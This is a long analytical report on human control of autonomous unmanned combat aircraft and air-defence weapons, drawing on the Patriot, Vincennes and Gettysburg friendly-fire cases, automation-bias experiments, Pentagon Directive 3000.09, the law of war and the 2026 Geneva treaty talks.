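Ukraine's use of drones shows that large numbers alone do not make a swarm. An operator who steers a first-person-view drone throughout its flight cannot neglect it at all, so the fan-out is one. Software that guides the drone over the last stretch barely changes this. If it takes over for the final 15 seconds after the operator has flown for ten minutes, the fan-out rises only to 1.025.

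The Hornet, which analysts say can find its own targets, is at the other extreme. If nobody has to attend to a drone after launch, one person could launch hundreds, limited mainly by how fast a crew can prepare them. But if an operator had to approve each target, drones would again have to wait their turn. Ukraine could not easily have a few people send many drones and also have a person check every target.

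In a swarm, what happens to one drone changes what the others do. If one Hornet destroys a truck, for example, the next has to learn of it and look for another target. Sending hundreds of Hornets is therefore not enough to make them a swarm. The analysts describe what each drone can do and how many Ukraine can launch, but do not establish that the drones share such information. Jamming makes sharing difficult because the drones need radio links with one another as well as with their operators. Even without an enemy, network failures repeatedly stopped the OFFSET robots.

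### What recent demonstrations showed

The same test helps in judging demonstrations by China and the United States. Neither China's September 2025 parade nor its video of a GJ-11 in formation with a J-20 shows any aircraft responding to what another found.

Two US Navy drones came closer to swarm behaviour in December 2025, when they responded to simulated intruders. It would count as swarm behaviour only if they coordinated to divide the intruders between them, and the Navy's account does not specify whether they did that or each defended its own patrol location. Two drones would also hardly strain an operator, so the demonstration provides little evidence about workload.

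Even the pilot workload tests at Eglin Air Force Base paired each crewed fighter with only one unmanned jet. None of these Chinese or American flights showed one pilot directing as many as three unmanned jets, the lowest number proposed.

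## Does a human veto work when there are only seconds to use it?

A pilot with too little time to approve every shot could let unmanned aircraft fire by default and step in only to stop a mistake. Air defence crews have supervised weapons in this way since the 1980s, and their record is discouraging. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries under human supervision shot down two friendly aircraft. In one case the crew had about a minute to decide. To veto a mistake, a crew needs enough time, information that the machine has not already used, and a readiness to doubt the machine.

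### Weapons that can fire by themselves

Patriot is a US Army system that fires long-range missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it holds fire until an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly fighters and airliners, so the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles that left too little time for a person to direct each step, so crews switched to automatic. No friendly aircraft was lost,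 and the Army came to trust the mode.

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship at close range. In manual mode, an operator presses a button to fire at the target the gun is tracking. In automatic mode, the gun finds and tracks targets by itself, and fires at anything that meets set limits on speed and course. Its shells are effective only within about 1.5 kilometres, a distance a missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses in five seconds. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse enemy radar. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at the cloud, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri.

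Aegis connects a warship's radars, computers and missiles. Its modes range from one in which a person orders each launch to one called Auto-Special, in which the ship fires at any track that matches rules the crew has entered, unless someone stops it. Because the rules can differ by type of threat, a crew can approve each shot at an aircraft while leaving sea-skimming missiles to the computer.

### A minute to judge a Tornado

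On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the crew's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

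The crew did make one check, using identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its IFF equipment had lost power without warning the men on board. The battery could also have checked in a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

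The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They could have waited, and the inquiry thought the system would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

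The British inquiry named eight contributory factors, including the crew's training, the rules of engagement, the routing of aircraft and the Tornado's faulty IFF. Another, dating from long before the flight, was the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many types available worldwide and was so broad that a Tornado coming in to land matched it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the existing rules.

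The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, so they seem to have approved the shot rather than failed to veto it. The difference mattered little, since they had almost no evidence apart from the computer's label and an unanswered IFF query.

### An order that fired a missile

After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to give people a chance to recheck a target before a battery fired. Hawley explains that they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. A battery could then track a target and prepare to engage it, but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

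On 2 April, radio interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles or forgot it in the rush, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed ballistic missile's expected position. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

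The official investigation held the soldiers more responsible. Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reports that investigators traced the shooting to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch and had not done so. Hawley considers this judgment hindsight and doubts that the crew even knew they had hit an aircraft.

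The time the director had to stop an interceptor after launch would depend on its distance from the target. An interceptor averaging 1,000 metres per second takes 20 seconds to reach a target 20 kilometres away. In that time the director would have to notice a launch he had not meant to order, find a reason to doubt the track and get an abort order to the right battery. For comparison, a pilot who meets unexpected traffic may need 12.5 seconds to begin a turn. Twenty seconds might be enough for a director who already suspects a false track, but probably not for one who thinks a ballistic missile is on its way.

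### Why the alarms were less reliable than the system

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

Of the 11 targets that Patriot led crews to fire at, nine were missiles and two were friendly aircraft, or 18 per cent, the figure that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory also gives. The friendly share was this high because real missiles were so rare. But the batteries fired at a friendly aircraft only about once in 20,500 sorties, so an operator who watched thousands of aircraft pass safely had good reason to consider the system reliable.

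If an operator does not know which alarms are false, vetoing more often spares some friendly aircraft but also lets missiles through. Stopping one in five of the 11 engagements at random would, on average, spare 0.4 friendly aircraft and let 1.8 missiles through. To do better, the operator needs evidence from outside the computer's classification, such as a flight plan or another unit's radar.

The Defense Science Board found that batteries often lacked this evidence. Links between Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis ships were poor, and a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The board also criticised the largely automatic operating method, under which operators learned to trust the software. That method suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with more than 4,000 friendly sorties for each enemy missile.

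### When the people were wrong

People can misjudge a target even when the machine is tracking it correctly, although the case for a human veto often assumes that a person will notice what the machine has missed. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 even though the ship's radar was tracking the airliner correctly. All 290 people on board died, according to *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655*.

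The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the events from the ship's data tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers, who was fighting a gun battle with Iranian boats, learned of a possible air threat about four minutes before he decided. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

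Early on, an operator picked up an IFF code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator's equipment did not follow a moving target automatically, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14, and it did not answer radio warnings.

When the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, Rogers's air-warfare officer asked to fire. Rogers held off because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that might have confirmed the threat. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute, so waiting until it was nine miles away gained him about two minutes. But the information he received got worse towards the end of that time. A crew member reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing. The air-warfare officer passed this on without checking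 the screen in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising. The large display Rogers was using could not show altitude.

Medical specialists advising the investigators suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack reject or misread data that contradict that expectation. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, quotes the investigation's conclusion that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

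Senior officers disagreed over how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching without answering and could have attacked even from its true altitude. Both men endorsed the decision to fire. If Crowe was right, a correct altitude reading might not have saved the airliner, and Rogers would have needed some positive sign that it was civilian.

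A more recent case combined faulty equipment with human error. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s in the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement then attacking the fleet. The two people in the first jet ejected before a missile hit it, and a second missile narrowly missed the other jet. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF and the data link that shares aircraft positions had both been failing, and that the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working.

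According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), the Navy's investigation found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the information he had.

Stopping the engagement was as difficult as deciding whether to fire. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the battle watch captain did not give the order to cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

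In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack. All six crew members survived. Ryan's *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* reports that the cause was still under investigation, so it is unclear whether a person or an automatic mode was at fault.

### Experiments on machine advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is easier to measure in a laboratory than in a war. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated drone strikes with 558 participants. They saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian and choose whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them.

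The robot gave random advice, but people reversed their identification about 58 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them in the first experiment (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time. If someone that accurate reverses 60 per cent of the answers a random adviser disputes, their accuracy on those answers falls from 70 to 46 per cent.

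The participants were not necessarily foolish. They were unsure of their memory, and a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have been worth following. They were also volunteers with no training in identifying targets, and nobody died if they were wrong. But the crew that shot down the Tornado was in a similar position, with an ambiguous target and a machine whose error rate they did not know.

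Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024) tested a task closer to air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an algorithm. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A short course on AI might therefore make an operator worse at using a veto. The size of that risk among soldiers is uncertain, because the sample came from the general public and a survey cannot reproduce months of watching a radar.

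Neither experiment shows how people's use of advice changes as they get less time. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2022) varied the time, but on a civilian task in which people predicted students' results with help from an AI. People who had more time were better at moving away from a wrong suggestion. They had between 10 and 25 seconds, so even the shortest time was twice as long as the five-second veto in the imagined defence against cruise missiles.

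### Responsibility without control

The F/A-18 case illustrates a serious objection to late vetoes. The tactical director had the authority to abort the missile, so the Army board could blame him for not using it. But he did not understand what his order would do, and the false track gave him no obvious reason to intervene. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a system that he or she barely controls, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

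In Hawley's experience, developers and commanders claimed to meet the Pentagon's demand for "positive human control" of automated weapons even when that control meant little more than "a warm body" at the console. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

Even a weak veto may stop some mistakes, and a battery with no abort button would be worse. How much the veto helps depends on how often people catch a wrong shot, and neither the inquiries nor Hawley gives a count of successful vetoes. Investigators examine the aircraft that crews shot down, but a crew that stops a wrong shot may leave no public record, so the shootings prove that supervision can fail but not how often it does.

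The objection is also weaker when the supervisor has real choices. On the Gettysburg, people decided to fire, and the captain lost his command a little over a month later. He could have held fire, although nobody had told the sailors on watch that their IFF was broken. Those who knew about the faults and didn't report them were partly responsible.

### Can design rescue a late veto?

The inquiries most strongly support changes made before the last minute. Better identification would have helped most directly. The British inquiry concluded that an encrypted IFF reply from the Tornado would have prevented the aircraft from being classified as a missile and attacked. The Defense Science Board found that this type of IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Crews also need to know when the equipment fails. After the Tornado inquiry, a senior RAF commander recommended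 a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a check with controllers after takeoff.

Another remedy is to make the judgement earlier. The inquiry thought the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. An officer could have narrowed it before the war, with days to think instead of a minute. This is evidence from a single accident, but it is clear how an earlier judgement could help, because the Tornado would probably not have matched a narrower description. However, a narrower description might also miss a weapon nobody expected.

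Limits on the type of target are less reliable than they appear. The batteries that shot down the F/A-18 were in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles, and an F/A-18 does not fly like one. The limit failed because the track was false and the interceptor then homed in on the aircraft that was there. A limit on area protects against this kind of error if it keeps friendly aircraft away from areas where missiles may be flying. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for that purpose. The Tornado had followed the published route, but the route's planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

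Limiting how long the automatic mode is on should also help, though these accidents provide no evidence of this. Two wrong engagements in 30 days is one every 15 days. If commanders could predict attacks well enough to use the mode for only one hour a day, and mistakes were spread evenly over time, the average would fall to about one a year. The real improvement would be smaller, because an expected attack brings more aircraft into the air, more radio interference and more frightened people.

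The evidence on slowing the machine is mixed. A delay helps only if the crew can use it to learn something and the defended target can survive it. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but Rogers waited for about two minutes and still shot down an airliner. Keeping the launchers on standby gave people a pause before the F/A-18 was hit, but an ambiguous order wasted it. After that shooting, the US Air Force, which controlled the airspace, went further and barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot shot down no more friendly aircraft in the war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. Hawley thinks such permission would often come too late against a real missile.

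The Vincennes case supports better displays. Crowe recommended showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest. This would have let Rogers check the false report at a glance. It would have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado much less, because their display already showed the computer's wrong label clearly. They needed to see why the computer had chosen that label and how easily a friendly aircraft could match it.

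Training has the most disappointing record. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, while their skill at following other aircraft declined. The Army later added cases like those of 2003 to its courses and taught crews to question the computer's classification. But Hawley reports that the courses were not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Even a well-trained operator has trouble staying alert in a job that Major General Michael Vane described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

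Unlike a Patriot battery or a cruiser, an unmanned aircraft has no crew on board to lose, so a commander can order it to hold fire when its operator does not answer. That order puts the aircraft at risk, but it avoids shooting down a friendly fighter or an airliner by mistake. A commander has less freedom to wait when the unmanned aircraft is protecting a crewed fighter or an airfield, because the delay then puts other people at risk.

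## What do military rules and international law require of the human?

The US Air Force promises that a person will decide on every weapon release, but neither Pentagon policy nor any treaty requires this. Pentagon policy calls for an "appropriate" level of human judgment without specifying the level. The law of war requires people who plan or decide on an attack to judge its target and its likely effect on civilians, but states disagree about whether one judgment can cover many shots. In November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a treaty that might have settled the disagreement.

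### How Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It classifies a weapon by who selects the targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition covers weapons that an operator supervises and can stop (human on the loop) as well as those that run unsupervised (human out of the loop).

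A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track objects, suggest which one to attack, choose when to fire and guide the missile. A pilot who launches an AMRAAM at a chosen aircraft is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, even though the missile has to find that aircraft again with its own radar. Other governments distinguish semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons differently, and Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

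Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define these levels. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the United States said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. On that reading, the commander who allowed automatic fire in a block of airspace over the sea for ten minutes exercised human judgment, even if nobody looked at any of the missiles.

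A fixed standard would be hard to write for both a five-second defence and a strike planned over hours. But without one, an operator who thinks a plan leaves too little to human judgment cannot cite a specific requirement that the plan fails to meet.

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews, joined by the official responsible for research at the first and the official responsible for acquisition at the second. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and reduces the risk of unintended attacks. They also check that the weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions and, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator. The deputy secretary of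 defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, but can't waive the separate legal review.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews if they have no autonomous mode. Supervised autonomous weapons are also exempt when they defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave too little time or bring too many targets for a person to handle each one. The 2023 version adds an exemption for supervised weapons defending remotely piloted and autonomous vehicles. In all these defensive cases, the weapon may select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. The defensive exemptions were meant to cover weapons such as Patriot and Phalanx.

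### Three unmanned aircraft under the directive

An unmanned jet whose pilot checks each target and approves each missile is a semi-autonomous weapon. It needs no senior review, provided that its software has no mode for choosing targets itself. The exemption therefore depends on the aircraft's design as well as on how pilots use it. If an air force switches to another supplier's mission software and the new software includes such a mode, the same jet would need both reviews.

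The 2012 version of the directive also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned aircraft from responding to a lost link by attacking a target that no operator had selected. The weapon could still complete an attack on a target that the pilot had already approved.

An unmanned jet with orders to defend an area is harder to classify. If it intercepts intruders and waits for permission to fire, it is still semi-autonomous. If it may fire unless someone stops it, it is a supervised autonomous weapon, and whether it needs senior review depends on what it defends. Shooting down cruise missiles heading for an occupied airfield seems close to what the exception for bases covers, but that exception is for local defence, and a jet 150 kilometres out to sea might fall outside it. A jet that attacks any unidentified aircraft over open water, with no base or vehicle to protect, would need senior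 review.

A swarm with permission to attack a type of target is an autonomous weapon, and no exception covers its offensive use. A swarm's classification therefore depends largely on what counts as a "specific group" of targets. A commander who orders a swarm to destroy the 12 missile launchers in this morning's photographs has selected a group, so the swarm is semi-autonomous. If the order is to destroy any launcher within a 20-kilometre square, software decides which objects belong to the group. An order to attack "the launchers along this road" falls between the two, and the directive gives no test for classifying it.

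None of these three uses is forbidden. The directive requires senior officials to examine the weapon before the second or third is introduced, but once they have agreed, it does not require a person to approve each attack.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The doctrine also says US forces may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems".

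The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tools they use. Its guidance covers planning and carrying out attacks, so a new weapon still needs the reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This overstates what the rules require, because the directive permits autonomous weapons. Patriot and Phalanx can fire without a person's approval in their automatic modes, so the claim about AI can be true only if "AI" excludes older weapons that follow fixed rules.

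In June, President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (2026). His memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The report appeared on 8 June, so the deadline was no later than about 6 September. By early December there was no public sign of a new directive. The Pentagon might have missed the deadline, or it might have revised the policy without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

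Meanwhile, the department plans for a new command for unmanned forces to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). None of the memo's deadlines concerns Directive 3000.09.

Congress could turn parts of the policy into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would have to give them enough data to monitor it and record how it selected its targets. The draft would also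 ban using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These provisions would affect a swarm more than a jet whose pilot approves each shot, because an operator needs a working radio link to intervene. They may require only that the swarm have a stop command, or they may require it to stop by itself if jamming cuts the link.

The committee also wants a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could show how often supervisors stop a wrong shot, which the inquiries into past shootings do not. The draft assigns the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that weapons work against adaptive enemies, although the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

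The provisions do not appear to have become law. On 17 November Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and no public report of its enactment had appeared by early December. If Congress drops the provisions from this bill, they could return next year. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Senator Jack Reed as next in line to chair the committee from January, and the committee based most of the provisions' text on a bill that he and Senator Chris Coons had introduced.

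### What the law of war asks of a person who attacks

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has not ratified it but accepts its basic principles on attacks as binding. The treaty defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence, so shooting down an incoming aircraft counts as an attack.

**Distinction** means the attacker may aim only at combatants and military objects. In air combat this mostly requires identifying the aircraft, since a bomber is a lawful target and an airliner normally is not.

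**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A pilot who wants to shoot down a bomber over a town has to consider where the wreckage might fall. If the bomber is about to destroy a hospital, the advantage may justify a risk that would be excessive if the bomber were flying home without bombs.

**Precautions** are steps to assess and reduce civilian harm before an attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and timing that spare civilians. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the situation, so an officer who has two hours must check more than an officer who has 20 seconds.

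These duties fall on people. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual states that the law does not require an autonomous weapon to make legal judgements, and that a person who uses one remains responsible for using it lawfully. An aircraft's software may distinguish a cruise missile from an airliner, but a person has to decide whether it does so reliably enough for the place where the aircraft will fly.

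### One judgement or twenty?

The treaty does not specify how much violence makes up a single attack. If a commander sends out a swarm that later hits 20 vehicles, this could be one attack or 20. The answer determines whether the commander can make the required judgements once, when activating the swarm, or someone has to make them again before each strike.

Those who accept a judgement made at activation can cite existing practice. Armed forces have long fired missiles that find their targets only after launch, and the law treats the launch as the human decision. When they ratified the protocol, Britain and several other countries declared that they would assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole rather than of its isolated parts. A commander could therefore weigh the value of destroying 20 launchers against the total harm expected from the operation.

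Opponents reply that nobody can verify a target that nobody has identified. Checking that a description fits enemy launchers in general doesn't confirm that the object beside a particular clinic is a launcher. The duty to cancel an attack also has little practical value if no person sees anything after the weapon is activated. The protocol also forbids bombarding a town as though several clearly separate military targets in it were one, so a commander who bombarded 20 launchers spread around a town as a single target would break that rule, whatever weapon was used.

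The commander's original judgement that the airspace is empty of civilian aircraft becomes less reliable over time. Suppose civilian aircraft enter a block of airspace at random, once every two hours on average. The chance that at least one enters is about 8 per cent during a ten-minute authorisation and 95 per cent during a six-hour one. Even 8 per cent would be too high without another safeguard, such as a reliable way of recognising airliners.

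The wording of the law does not support a general rule that a human must approve every strike, nor does it let a single order give unlimited permission. One decision could reasonably cover a salvo of cruise missiles that arrives within ten minutes over an empty sea. One decision covering launchers in a town is much harder to defend, because people and vehicles move and each strike may endanger different civilians.

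### Meaningful human control and its rivals

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, wants new rules to settle such cases. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the Geneva conference, calls on states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Campaigners have used this phrase since about 2013. It suggests that a person must be able to affect what the weapon does, whereas someone can exercise "appropriate judgment" beforehand and then have no further influence. But the word "meaningful" is no more precise on its own than "appropriate".

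The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict well enough, and on those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, its 2021 position would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes. It would also keep the weapons away from civilians and require human supervision with a chance to intervene.

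The ICRC would therefore accept the jet whose pilot approves each shot, as well as some weapons that fire without individual approval. A supervised defence against cruise missiles over an empty sea might be acceptable. A swarm could attack launchers only within tight limits, and it could not hunt soldiers at all. Directive 3000.09 allows officials to impose similar limits, but it does not ban weapons that select people as targets, which could still be approved after senior review.

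The position Britain's Ministry of Defence set out in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That involvement can be supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance, so the British position is close to the American one. At the 2026 conference Britain favoured a non-binding agreement, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

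China has supported a ban since 2018 but defines the weapons to be banned very narrowly. In a paper that year, it listed features including no human involvement at any stage of the task, no way to end the attack once it has started, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. A swarm with a stop button would fall outside that definition. Bot Mutiny's summary lists China among the states that expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol in 2026. A protocol based on China's definition might not restrict any of the three aircraft considered here.

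Russia argues that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, as The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* reports. In earlier papers for the talks, Russia accepted that people should control them but wanted each state to choose the method. Russia is right that the law applies without a new treaty. But states that agree on the law still disagree about whether one judgement can cover 20 strikes, and a treaty could settle the question.

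### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties and separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In the preceding weeks, 163 states had supported a UN General Assembly committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

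The two strongest opponents, the United States and Russia, had already weakened the text in September. Their delegations spent about 15 hours amending a draft and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. That requirement would have settled much of the dispute over 20 strikes.

The conference opened on 16 November, and most states supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegates weakened the proposal. By the last night, they had replaced "protocol" with "an instrument", leaving open whether it would be binding. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate"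 and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

Løvold, who favours a treaty, holds the United States and Russia jointly responsible, but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia stalled in bad faith while the Americans looked for wording everyone could accept. Both accounts could be true, since the United States also opposed a binding treaty and could seek consensus on a weaker text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, names Israel as a third opponent.

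The result gives a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity. The new mandate goes somewhat further than the group's 2023 mandate, which was only to formulate "elements" of an instrument. But any member can still block the outcome in 2028, including a recommendation on whether the instrument should be legally binding.

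States that want a treaty sooner can negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties bind only the states that joined, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, their unmanned combat aircraft would remain subject only to the existing law of war and to rules that each government can change by itself.

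## Does faster combat make fuller autonomy unavoidable?

Without a new treaty, each government can decide for itself how much human approval its unmanned combat aircraft need. Some advocates of autonomous weapons think that the speed of combat will leave governments no real choice. The argument has four steps:

1. The side that acts faster usually wins.
2. Waiting for a person to approve each attack costs enough time to lose the fight.
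3. An opponent will therefore stop waiting for approval.
4. Every air force that wants to win then has to do the same.

Software already keeps fighters stable and can fly them in a dogfight, so the argument matters mainly for the authority to attack.

### Machine pilots and "hyperwar"

Byrnes argued in 2014 that speed would make fuller autonomy unavoidable in air combat. He expected a machine to make millions of corrections in the time a person takes to react to a simple signal, and he concluded that a human pilot could never win a direct contest with a fully autonomous aircraft. His hypothetical autonomous fighter, the FQ-X, could also pass on what it learned just before it was destroyed, so the same tactic might never work twice, whereas an air force that loses a veteran pilot has to train a replacement. Byrnes expected an arms race to follow. Once a rival had such aircraft, crewed fighters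 would survive only with the help of similar machines or some new way to counter them.

An aircraft cannot use millions of corrections in a quarter of a second, because even an agile fighter takes longer than that to respond. The agents that beat human pilots in 2020 issued about a dozen commands in that time.

John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran the AI company SparkCognition, applied the idea to war as a whole. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes their article "On Hyperwar", in which they imagine autonomous weapons that choose their actions in real time without people. They expected human decision-making to shrink in the vast majority of war's processes. In *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), they called for safer AI systems whose decisions people can understand. A summary of their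 talk by the research company NSI suggests that the time to complete Boyd's loop could fall almost to zero.

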